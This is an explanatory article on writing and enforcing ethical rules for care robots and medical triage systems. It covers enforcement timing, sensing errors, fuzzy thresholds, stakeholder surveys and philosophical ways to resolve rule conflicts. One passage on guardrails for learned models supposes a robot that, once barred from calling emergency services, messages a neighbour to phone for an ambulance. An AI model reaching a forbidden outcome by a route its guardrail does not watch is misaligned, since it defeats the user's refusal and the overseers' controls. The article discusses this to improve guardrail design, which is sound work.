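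Enforcement delays were negligible for rules whose time limits run to minutes. The test program, running on a small wheeled robot, received the required response an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. The state machine accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the average.

To see how the delay grows, the researchers also built 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each and ran 5,500 cases. The time the state machine needed rose roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but rule sets with about 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds. The largest rule set the researchers found in earlier work had 39 rules, and sets of that size took 15 milliseconds on average. The state machine is therefore fast enough to enforce rule sets of the size people have written so far.

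The trial on ARI, a humanoid robot, was much smaller. It used only the exercise rule. When the conditions called for it, the robot displayed an exercise and asked how the user wanted to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept. The ARI prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest before the next exercise or a deadline for an emergency call. They also acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation and that they tested only a few deployments. Their definitions depend heavily on the rules being complete, because they count the robot as being in an "ethics-respectful" state whenever no rule applies, even if that is only because a needed rule is missing.

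Two shorter papers extend the method but add no measurements. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for a firefighting drone. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) builds the exceptions into the robot's program instead of adding a separate enforcer. Each exception becomes a "layer", an alternative version of the action that the program switches to when the exception applies.

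The ambiguity of "unless" reappears in this second design. Casadei and colleagues define the active exception in prose as the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. Their curtain rule makes the robot refuse to open the curtains if the user is undressed, but warn her and open them if she is also distressed. If the user is dressed and distressed, the robot must warn her before opening the curtains under the prose definition but not under the formula. The warning matters little, but in the mealtime rule the same difference determines whether a nurse is told about a patient at risk.

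### When the readings are wrong

None of this work tests whether the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. The dressing study checked a model, in which a measure's value is whatever the model reads. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately simulated the robot's perception so that its sensors would not interfere with the test conditions. That was a reasonable way to isolate the enforcer, but it does not show how often a real robot would apply the right rule.

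A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a robot detects 95% of falls and, when a fallen user refuses help, recognises the refusal 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it handles a refused fall correctly in 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of cases, or about 86%. Out of 1,000 refused falls:

- it handles 855 correctly;
- it detects 95 but mistakes the refusal for agreement, and calls for help against the user's wishes;
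- it misses 50 altogether.

In the 50 missed falls, the robot makes no unwanted call, but only by luck, since the same failure would leave a user who did want help lying on the floor. In the other 95 cases, the robot obeys R3, which requires the call once the robot has read humanAssents as true. A log of its rule-following would therefore show no violation, and a proof of conformance would still be valid.

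The total depends little on whether the errors are independent. If the two rates stay the same, it can rise to at most 90% when the errors tend to occur together, for instance because the user is lying face down in a noisy kitchen, and it falls to 85% when they never coincide.

Repairing a rule can make the robot's errors more frequent. The revised rule R3' also depends on whether the user is responsive, so the robot now needs three correct readings to handle a refused fall correctly. If it judges responsiveness correctly 95% of the time, again independently, it handles only about 81% of these cases correctly. The repair is probably still worth making because it protects people who cannot speak, but a conflict checker would show only its benefits and not the added errors.

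Engineers can also choose which mistakes the robot is more likely to make. Suppose it also recognises agreement 90% of the time, and calls for help only if it hears "yes" to two separate questions. If all the errors are independent, it correctly handles about 94% of falls where the user refuses help, up from 86%, but a user who wants help gets a call only about 77% of the time, down from 86%. R3 doesn't cover this choice, though it affects users as much as the length of the ban does. Stakeholders debating the rule should see these numbers too.

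Readings can also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues note that a person's consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second, and that engineers have to decide how often to update each measure. If the robot asks too rarely, it may act on an answer the user has since changed, but users who are asked too often may start saying yes just to be left alone.

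Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the rule language to represent uncertainty about the environment. Engineers could then calculate how often a robot is likely to apply a rule correctly. They would first need error rates measured with the people who will use the robot, because speech software that works well for healthy adults may do worse with a frightened older person who has just hit her head.

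### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

Many of the rules also depend on conditions such as distress, which, unlike a fall, have no sharp boundary. For example, the dressing robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if her distress is above medium, so someone has to set the upper limit of medium distress.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, January 2026) proposed using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A quite calm user would have a distress value of 0, a normal one 0.5 and a quite distressed one 1. The robot would use a set of rules to estimate this value from the user's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, and then convert it into a decision about the curtains.

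Being dressed is defined in a similar way. The user gives each type of clothing a score and sets a threshold, 0.8 in the example. A dress scores 1 and is enough by itself. One sock scores 0.12 and a hat 0.11, so a user wearing only those has a total of 0.23 and counts as undressed. The advantage is that the user decides what counts as dressed for her, and her decision can be inspected.

The method can still produce simple errors. The printed algorithm counts each distinct score only once, so that several pairs of socks don't count as a full outfit. But if a user gives tops and trousers 0.5 each, wearing both also scores only 0.5, and the robot treats her as undressed.

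A deeper problem is that the heart-rate scale matches common advice about exercise. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi class 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and anything above 180 as high. The usual estimate of a 40-year-old's maximum heart rate is 180, and 90 to 153 is 50% to 85% of that. A frightened person sitting still at 120 beats per minute would be classed as medium, the same as someone on a brisk walk. The other signs might correct this, but body temperature and blood pressure don't measure distress directly either.

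Fuzzy logic makes the judgement more gradual, but there is still a final cut-off because the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed. It also gives people a record of how the robot reached its decision, which they can question and adjust. Vagueness matters when the robot has to decide whether the user is highly distressed. It does not weaken a conflict check, because the solver considers both the case in which she is and the case in which she is not.

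### When a learned model chooses the actions

For the conformance check, engineers must be able to draw the robot's decisions as a diagram of states. This is difficult when a machine-learning model chooses the actions, because its behaviour comes from training and is not written down as states. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that systems which learn and adapt in use cannot be fully verified during development, and they propose also checking decisions at runtime.

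Calinescu and colleagues suggest using the rules both to train the model and to constrain it once the robot is in use. They would train it on labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls with and without assent. The same rules would then act as guardrails, a form of runtime enforcement that monitors the model's decisions and blocks or requires certain actions. Training can make violations rarer but does not rule them out, so any guarantee has to come from the guardrails. These are small enough to verify, and engineers can update them without retraining the whole model.

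The guardrails need as much care as the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe one for R3' that prevents an emergency call after a fall "unless humanAssents holds", with an exception for a smoke alarm. Taken literally, this would block a call for an unconscious user, which is the fault R3' was meant to correct. The description also leaves out the one-minute limit on the ban. This is a short prose summary, but a programmer could easily build the guardrail from it, and rechecking the original rules would not reveal the mistake.

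Banning a specific event is also less reliable with flexible models. A ban on CallEmergencySupport stops the robot from using that function, but if a user has refused an ambulance, a model that can send messages might message a neighbour to phone for one, and the guardrail would detect no forbidden event. Engineers can list every action a fixed program might take and decide which to ban, but for a learned model that combines general tools, they have to describe the outcome they want to prevent, and the robot has to recognise that outcome from its own readings.

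A guardrail can also repeat the model's mistakes. If both rely on the same speech recogniser and it misrecognises a "no", the guardrail may approve the very call it was meant to prevent. A separate microphone or a wrist-worn button would give the guardrail independent evidence of what the user wants.

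## What surveys say about stakeholders' values

Guardrails and conflict checkers both work from written rules, so they depend on stakeholders having values settled enough to write down. In surveys and interviews, patients, carers and clinicians mostly name the same values, including safety, privacy and autonomy. They agree much less about the exceptions to these values, and the exceptions in a SLEEC rule often determine what happens to the patient.

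### Refusal, privacy and escalation

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 people connected with a nursing home (8 caregivers, 5 residents, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders) about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees described what mattered to them and then picked the three most important values from a set of 14 cards.

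All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses therapy has the final decision. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. A rule writer would have to choose between a robot that accepts the first refusal and one that accepts a refusal only after two attempts at persuasion. Both leave the final decision to the resident, but the second makes her refuse more than once.

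The groups disagreed more sharply about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but caregivers worried that some residents could not judge the danger. One caregiver said that safety comes first in such cases. Residents also disagreed with each other about privacy. Some were content for the robot to knock and come in, but another wanted it to ask permission.

A rule writer who ranked values by how often people mentioned them would have been misled. People mentioned competence most often, and autonomy less often than safety, privacy and responsibility. But when asked specifically about refusing therapy, every group put autonomy above care.

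Zhong and Schmiedel also summarise a study in which Kim and colleagues gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. In one, an older adult does not take medicine despite a robot's reminders, and the two groups reached similar decisions. In the other, a robot films the bathroom to detect falls and the user asks it to stop. Medical staff stressed the user's dignity and wanted the robot to respect the request immediately, while caregivers saw the filming as necessary to their duty of care. The findings led to software that analyses joint movements instead of storing the camera data, although the user still has a camera in her bathroom.

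People are similarly divided over escalation, or when a system should alert someone else. In the interviews for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), older adults with memory impairment feared that an AI agent would tell their caregivers about their decline, particularly in their driving, while several caregivers feared unsafe driving. Requiring the agent to report unsafe driving would reassure those caregivers but do what the older adults feared.

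### Clinicians and the public on triage

*Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage* reports interviews with nine practitioners who had emergency experience in the NHS. They discussed current triage and then DAISY, which they knew only from a description. Most welcomed the idea, mainly because it could save time. A language model scored the emotional tone of the transcripts from −1 to +1, and the passages about DAISY averaged 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the interviews as a whole. These scores measure only tone, so a practitioner who objected to one of the system's rules could still have a positive score.

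Among other concerns, the practitioners worried that DAISY might miss signs such as a grey complexion, unusual quietness, or a feeling that something is wrong although the numbers are normal. A SLEEC rule cannot easily express this concern because DAISY cannot yet measure whether a patient "looks ill". The practitioners disagreed about sensitive disclosures. One thought that patients might find it easier to tell a machine about domestic abuse, but another expected an automated system to do badly in such cases.

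In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the UK public what harm medical AI might do, using DAISY as an example. Seventeen identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. Eleven trusted medical AI with reservations or only sometimes, and four did not trust it. Fifteen named unequal access as a significant harm, 11 named bias and 11 named inaccuracy. The participants were divided over whether AI should ever make decisions without a clinician.

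Participants in both studies raised the problem that DAISY might not understand some patients, for example because of an accent. One practitioner suggested leaving these patients to human staff and letting DAISY handle the average patient, which would still reduce the workload. Members of the public described the same problem as exclusion. A rule that sends patients to the triage nurse whenever DAISY fails to understand them would satisfy the practitioner, and the patients might accept it too, unless the queue for the nurse was longer.

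### How the question changes the answer

*Ethics 4.0* reports a study in which people who were not health professionals judged how a robot or a human responded to a patient who refused medicine. They rated a robot or human who respected the refusal as warmer and more morally acceptable, but one who overrode it as more competent and trustworthy. A survey that measured only trust in the robots would therefore support the opposite rule from one that measured the moral acceptability of their actions.

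Different survey methods can also produce different rankings of the same concerns. In the experiment in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between imaginary medical visits. A clinician's involvement made them 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, compared with 32.5 points for AI that performed better than a specialist. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, researchers asked people directly about consultations before surgery. Participants reportedly preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate chatbot on its own, although the paper's text and its printed question label the two options in opposite ways. The two results are compatible because the situations differed, but a developer could cite whichever one suited its product.

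The 18.4-point effect is also an average, so it could mean that most people mildly prefer a clinician, or that a smaller group insists on one and the rest do not mind. Published data sometimes show how opinions are divided. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 62.0% of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to assist diagnosis. The figure was 46.2% among patients with no knowledge of AI and 79.7% among self-described experts.

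### Whether people give the same answer twice

Even one person's view may not be settled. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

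When almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, individuals repeated their own choice about 99% of the time. On controversial questions, they departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 10–15% according to its discussion. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

These rates are larger than they sound, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer at most half the time. On the most evenly divided question, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient, and participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time on average. A calculation that is not in the paper, based on its published average and spread, suggests that two randomly chosen answers from the same person to that question would differ about one time in five.

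Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial questions in the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, the predictions matched 79.6% of the time on average for sessions from the same person and 73.4% for sessions from different people. For an artificial decision-maker that never changed its policy, they matched only 88.6% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the modelling.

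*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, more often when a question involved more trade-offs. Some considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. People who return for several sessions may be more careful than those who drop out, so the true rate of change could be higher.

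When the interviewer asked for their reasons, some participants in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A changed answer may reflect better judgement or just tiredness. Rule writers should probably follow the first kind of change and disregard the second, but they cannot tell the two apart from the answers alone.

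Most of this evidence comes from people who had no stake in the decision and answered alone. Teams that write SLEEC rules discuss them first, which might make their judgements more stable or change them.

### Predicting how people want conflicts resolved

A system that knew its users' values might be able to resolve conflicts as they would wish. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, tested this idea with 396 online workers, using location sharing in families rather than medical treatment. Each participant played a parent or an eight-year-old child and wrote requests about who should share or receive a location. One request might require a child to share her location at the park, and another might forbid it between 3 and 5 pm. The two conflict if she is at the park at 4 pm.

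Participants divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility, first to show how much each value mattered in general and then to show how far each request supported it. The method predicts that people prefer the request whose chart is closer to their general one. For each value it calculates:

Preference for request 1 = |request 2 − general| − |request 1 − general|

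A request can lose the comparison by supporting a value too strongly. Suppose safety takes up 0.4 of the general chart, 0.5 of the chart for request 1 and 0.1 of the chart for request 2. The result is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which favours request 1. If safety took up 0.8 of the chart for request 1, the result would be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which favours request 2, although request 1 supports safety far more.

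Kayal and colleagues entered these results into statistical models, along with the order of the requests and whether each was a duty or a ban. They compared the models' predictions with participants' choices in 1,067 conflicts.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Order of the requests | 68.4% |
| Order, and the participant's own value charts | 72.3% |
| Order, and the participant's general chart with average charts for the requests | 74.4% |
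| Order, and whether each request was a duty or a ban | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Adding values to a model that used only the order of the requests improved its predictions, but the gain was only 0.3 percentage points when the model also included which request was a duty. Participants preferred the newer request 65.5% of the time and the duty 62.9% of the time. These preferences can conflict in healthcare. When the patient in the body sensor network example reduces her consent, a preference for the newest instruction supports her decision, while a preference for duties over bans supports continued monitoring.

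The participants also resolved conflicts between their own requests, and did not speak for the person who would have to comply. Kayal and colleagues studied this case first because it was the simplest. In home care, this would be like asking a daughter how to resolve a conflict between the monitoring and the privacy she had requested for her mother, without asking the mother.

### Who is missing from the samples

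The people who most need care are often the hardest to survey. The five nursing-home residents had to be well enough for an interview or group discussion, and a staff member accompanied the residents' focus group, which may have discouraged complaints. The nine triage practitioners could describe patients' needs only from their own perspective. In the location study, adults spoke on behalf of eight-year-olds.

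Relatives often answer for people who cannot answer for themselves. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a caregiver said that a robot helping patients in bed would need the patient's consent, or a family member's if the patient had dementia. But relatives have their own priorities. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* interviewed only-child caregivers who lived far from their parents, and they put health and safety first and weighed other ethical concerns against them. If relatives like these answer for patients with dementia, the rules will probably favour safety more than the patients themselves would. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, quotes a warning by Jenkins and Draper that helping older people and helping their carers may not be the same.

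### From survey answers to rules

When people disagree about something that affects only themselves, such as whether a robot should knock or ask permission, rule writers can include a measure that records each person's choice. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) offers some support for this approach, since models of individuals predicted kidney allocation choices better than a model of the whole group. A personal setting does not help when one person's choice affects another, as when a resident wants to walk alone and her caregiver has to look for her afterwards.

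Stakeholders need to be asked close questions more than once because their answers may change. Suppose a stakeholder answers ten questions about defeaters, each as close for her as the closest kidney question was for the average participant. If each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of changing by a second meeting, the chance that all ten stay the same is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The one-in-five rate from the kidney study may not apply to care robots, but whatever the true rate, a conflict checker's report would not show which rules came from close decisions.

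Stated preferences also need testing against what people do, because these studies relied on interviews, questionnaires and imagined cases and did not observe how people responded to a robot after a real fall. A woman who tells an interviewer that she would never want an ambulance may want one when she is on the floor in pain. ALMI's fall rule uses the answer she gives at that moment. A rule based on her earlier answer would prevent panic from overriding a considered decision, but it could hold her to a choice she no longer endorses.

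Larger and better samples would reduce many of these problems, but they would not show which answer is right. If nine out of ten caregivers said that a resident should not walk back alone, a developer would know which rule caregivers prefer, but not whether they are entitled to stop her or how much weight her own view should have against theirs.

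## Philosophical arguments about conflicting rules and contested values

Caregivers who want to stop a resident from walking back to her room alone disagree with her about values, whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. A conflict checker compares only the rules. Rule conflicts and value conflicts can therefore occur together or separately, as these examples show:

| | The rules conflict | The rules are consistent |
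|---|---|---|
| People's values conflict | A robot must give insulin within 10 minutes of the due time, but must not give a patient anything she has refused | The robot always accepts a refusal of insulin, and the patient's daughter thinks this is wrong |
| People's values agree | A robot must hand over a tablet within 30 minutes of waking the patient, but not before breakfast, which comes an hour after waking | The robot reads the label aloud before handing over a tablet, and everyone wants it to |

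The clash over the tablet is a drafting error, and a nurse could correct the deadline without wronging anybody. The daughter has a serious objection, but no checker will report it, because the rules are consistent.

When both kinds of conflict occur together, repairing the rules resolves only one. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) discusses W. D. Ross's view that a duty still counts as a reason even when a weightier duty overrides it. If the robot gives insulin to a patient who refused it, her refusal still counts against what it did. Rule writers could acknowledge this by requiring the robot to explain the decision to her and report it to a nurse. The checker would not prompt them to add such a rule, since the repaired set is consistent without it.

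### Two rule sets that both pass

Suppose two care homes write rules for the same robot, which can give insulin injections.

| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | when InsulinRefused then not GiveInsulin within 60 minutes | when InsulinRefused then GiveInsulin within 10 minutes |
| Nurse | when InsulinRefused then CallNurse within 5 minutes | when InsulinRefused then CallNurse within 5 minutes |

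If a patient refuses insulin at minute 0, home A's rules allow its robot to call a nurse at minute 2 and give no insulin for an hour, while home B's rules allow its robot to make the same call and inject the patient at minute 8. Neither set of rules contains a conflict or a redundant rule, so a checker passes both, although they give opposite orders about the same patient.

The checker would report a conflict if both insulin rules were in one file, but it can't detect the disagreement if only one side's rule is there. This happens when one side writes all the rules, or when one side gives way before anyone runs the software.

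The insufficiency check, which looks for harms that the rules allow, can also reveal the disagreement. The patient might list "the robot gives insulin within an hour of a refusal" as a harm, and her daughter might list "an hour passes after a refusal without insulin". Home B's rules allow the patient's harm, and home A's allow the daughter's. Every refusal leads to one harm or the other, so a set of rules could prevent both only by allowing no trace in which a patient refuses, and the checker would report that as a vacuous conflict. The stakeholders would then know that they want incompatible things, but only because both sides had been able to list the harms they feared.

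### When the user refuses her medicine

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case, in which a user refuses the medicine a care robot offers her. They map the decision on a decision ladder, a diagram that runs up one side from noticing a situation to choosing a goal, and down the other from the goal to the action. The ladder draws on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between automatic skills, stored rules and reasoning from knowledge.

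1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the user that her medicine is due.
2. She refuses, and the robot determines whether the medicine is critical to her health, like insulin, or non-critical, like a vitamin tablet.
3. At the top of the ladder, the possible actions are compared with two goals, preventing harm and respecting autonomy.
4. The robot carries out the tasks that serve the chosen goal.

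The robot can manage the skills and stored rules, but Townsend and colleagues think only people have the knowledge needed for the comparison at the top. People therefore make the choice in advance, and the robot stores it as a rule. In the example, preventing harm takes priority when the medicine is critical, and autonomy takes priority when it is not.

Defeaters then split each branch into further cases. If a critical medicine is not urgent, the robot has two hours. If a user keeps refusing a non-critical medicine, the robot contacts support staff. The paper gives the resulting rules in plain English and in the SLEEC language, and the two versions differ.

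| Medicine refused | Rule in plain English | Rule in the SLEEC language |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Stand off for 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Stand off for 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support at any time within 2 hours |
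| Non-critical, fewer than 10 refusals | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Non-critical, 10 refusals | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

For a medicine of medium urgency, the plain-English rule gives the user two hours to change her mind, while the formal rule gives her at most one minute. The formal rule for non-critical medicine also omits the ban on giving it. A robot could count her refusal of a vitamin, give it to her anyway, and still obey the rule. A conflict checker would accept the formal rules because the critical and non-critical cases never overlap.

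The outcome of the tenth refusal is unclear even in the prose. The rule is only to advise or call support, but according to the accompanying explanation, the support team needs to give the medicine. On that reading, a user who refused a vitamin ten times would lose her right to refuse it.

The rules also do not account for the user's reason for refusing. Mealtime insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously in someone who has not eaten, so a user who refuses both her lunch and her insulin may be right about the insulin. The three measures in the rules (whether the medicine is critical, how urgent it is, and the number of attempts) do not capture this. Townsend and colleagues call the example straightforward and say that real cases may require the robot to assess the user's emotional or cognitive state. Their framework provides a place to add new defeaters, but they admit it gives no assurance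 that anyone has found them all.

The case is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues leave gathering stakeholders' views for the ladder to future work. They also do not claim that any particular choice is morally correct. The ladder shows where people have to choose between preventing harm and respecting autonomy, but they still need a way to decide.

### Ranking the duties

The simplest method is to rank the principles in a fixed order. Everyone then knows in advance what the robot will do, and an inspector can check that it did it. Several bioethicists have proposed such rankings. According to Furlan, Tristram Engelhardt puts autonomy above beneficence, while Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser put non-maleficence above their other principles. In a strict ranking, the system satisfies the highest principle completely before it considers the next.

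A ranking's strictness is also its main weakness. If autonomy always comes first, the robot has to accept a patient's irritable "no" to an inhaler during an asthma attack. If preventing harm always comes first, the robot may gravely infringe a patient's autonomy to prevent a trivial harm, as Townsend and colleagues point out. People who agree on the ranking may also disagree about what the top principle requires. Non-maleficence could forbid the robot to inject a struggling patient, or could require the injection if the principle includes preventing harm.

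Ranking duties does not help when the same duty applies twice. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an unmanned ship that had to protect four merchant vessels from simultaneous pirate attacks but could reach only one. Each attack triggered the same standing order, so ranking the orders could not determine which vessel to save. Over 1,000 runs, the ship prevented the greatest loss in ransom when it considered both each vessel's ransom value and its own chance of arriving in time. A care robot would face the same problem if two residents fell at once at opposite ends of a building, but few care homes would want it to assign each resident a monetary value.

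Default logic answers the complaint about strictness by letting priorities change with the circumstances. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty treats a reason as a default, a rule that supports a conclusion unless something defeats it. Two defaults apply to the refused medicine:

- A critical medicine is due, so give it.
- The user refuses it, so do not give it.

Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, builds on Raymond Reiter's default logic. An "extension" in this logic is a set of conclusions that follows as many defaults as possible without contradiction and adds nothing that the defaults do not support. In this example, the robot gives the medicine in one extension and withholds it in the other. A priority between the defaults selects one extension, and in Horty's theory a default can itself establish that priority. For example, high urgency might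 be a reason to put the duty to give the medicine first.

The theory also covers reasons that fail without being outweighed, which philosophers call undercutting defeat. Suppose the user refuses her insulin because she has already injected it. The reason for giving her the dose has disappeared, so the robot has no duty for her autonomy to outweigh. A rule writer who thinks only about which principle is stronger could easily miss this, and the robot might give her a double dose.

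One objection is that the dispute about values becomes a dispute about priorities. High urgency may favour giving the medicine, while a refusal that the user discussed calmly with her doctor last month favours withholding it. Stakeholders must then rank these two considerations, and they cannot derive the ranking from logic. A defender can reply that the new question is narrower. People who would never agree on whether safety outranks autonomy might still agree that a considered refusal outranks urgency, which would settle this case.

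### Making the principles more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson objected to weighing principles against each other case by case. The problem with intuitive balancing, in the words Furlan quotes, is "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Richardson proposed specifying the principles instead, by adding detail about when, how and to whom they apply until it is clear what to do.

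In the case of the refused insulin, stakeholders might start with "respect the user's choices" and "prevent harm to the user". They could specify the first as "respect a refusal by a user who understands what will happen without the medicine" and the second as "prevent harm that the user has not knowingly accepted". The two principles then no longer conflict when a user refuses insulin and understands the consequences. Stakeholders don't have to assign numerical weights to autonomy and health, and the principles include the reason for the result.

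A critic can say that specifying a principle only hides the weighing. "Respect the user's choices unless her life is at risk" is also more specific than the original principle and also removes the conflict, but it gives the opposite answer. There must be a reason to prefer one specification to the other, and a critic will suspect that the reason is the same intuition about which principle weighs more.

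However, specification imposes a discipline that case-by-case weighing lacks. Whoever adopts the clause about understanding has to defend it as an interpretation of the original principle and accept its results for vitamins, antibiotics and blood tests as well as insulin. If a result seems plainly wrong, that is a reason to revise the clause for every case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook's four principles dominate medical ethics, moved from balancing to specification after their first few editions, but they still rely on balancing when a conflict is unavoidable. This suggests that specification can reduce, but not eliminate, the cases that people must decide by judgement alone.

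The SLEEC procedure takes this approach. In their 2022 paper, Townsend and colleagues describe each rule as stating part of what a principle already implied, and they expect that applying a principle to a new setting may change how people understand the principle.

### Letting the stakeholders' arguments compete

Ranking and specification are both meant to resolve conflicts between rules before the machine is in use. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed an adviser that works on conflicts as they arise. Each stakeholder has a software representative that contributes norms. The adviser builds arguments from these norms and determines which arguments attack one another.

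Their example is a smart home whose sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The law provides an argument for calling the police. The norms of the parents and the manufacturer provide arguments against it, because the parents want to deal with the matter themselves and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that smoking for medical purposes should not count as illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument.

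The adviser then looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other and can counter every attack from outside the set. It finds two, one containing the legal argument and the other containing the parents' and manufacturer's arguments. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues attach values to the arguments and assume this order of importance: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first has one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value attached to the other set, so the house calls the police.

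The result depends heavily on the assumed order of values, and also on the choice of principle. If responsibility ranked above legality and nothing else changed, the same calculation would lead the house not to call the police. Under the alternative, "elitist" principle, the two sets tie, because each contains health, the lowest value, and every value in the opposing set ranks at least as high. An adviser that appears to find agreement among the stakeholders may therefore be reporting an order of values that someone gave it.

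The method is more useful when a fact can settle the dispute. If the house had no evidence that the smoking was recreational, the teenager's argument would defeat the legal one. Only one set of arguments would remain, and the house would not call the police under any ranking of the values. The case of the user who has already injected her insulin is a medical example. Unlike a fixed ranking of principles, argumentation can separate disputes that a fact can settle from those that require a choice of values.

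*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a Jiminy architecture that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. The adviser first checks whether the relations among the arguments already resolve the dilemma. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms, since their joint expertise may resolve it. If both steps fail, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context. This order limits the damage a bad ranking can do, but the hardest cases still reach the last step. A patient who is overruled at that step is likely to ask who ranked her below her doctor. Townsend and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2022, arguing that handing complex moral questions to a machine would only shift people's disagreement to the legitimacy of the machine.

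### Deliberating without knowing one's place

If someone has to set the priorities, the stakeholders could do it together in a fair discussion. In the medication paper, Townsend and colleagues recommend the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where participants choose rules as if they did not know what position they would occupy. A nurse discussing refused insulin would have to consider that she might be the patient, the daughter or the person who answers the robot's calls at night.

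The veil is attractive because it removes reasons that nobody could defend openly. Nursing home managers who prefer persistent robots because refusals create paperwork could not use that argument if they might turn out to be the residents. The veil also has some experimental support. Townsend and colleagues cite work by Weidinger and McKee in which people who chose principles from behind a veil were more likely to favour the worst-off than people who knew their position.

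In the insulin case, it is hard to decide who is worst off. One participant may think it is the patient who becomes seriously ill because the robot accepted a refusal she made while confused. Another may think it is the patient whom a machine injects against her will in her own home. Both can follow Rawls's instruction and still write opposite rules, because being behind the veil keeps them from knowing their own position but doesn't determine how to compare the two harms.

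Deliberation can be defended without promising that it will produce agreement. Townsend and colleagues argued in 2022 that dialogue makes the resulting rules legitimate and identifies exactly where people disagree, although it may also reveal deeper disagreement than expected. Parties who cannot resolve their disagreement can still agree on a policy for such cases, such as having the robot follow each user's recorded preference about refusals.

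Legitimacy of this kind depends on who takes part. The medication paper mentions patients among the people to consult, but it lists doctors, nurses and carers as the stakeholders in its own scenario. Imagining a patient's view is a poor substitute for asking patients, especially since the surveys found that caregivers and residents disagree about exceptions even when they name the same values.

### Calling a person

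A robot could also leave the contested case to someone on the spot. A nurse who arrives after a refusal can learn things that no measure records, such as that the user dislikes the new injection pen or has been sick all morning. She can also negotiate, and a user who refuses medicine from a robot may accept it from her.

But a person takes time to arrive, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. Homes A and B both call a nurse within five minutes, but they still treat the patient in opposite ways. If the nurse takes 20 minutes to arrive, home B's robot will already have given the injection. Handing the decision to a person shortens the time the written rule applies, but the rule still favours one value over the other until then. With an inhaler, that time may cover the whole emergency.

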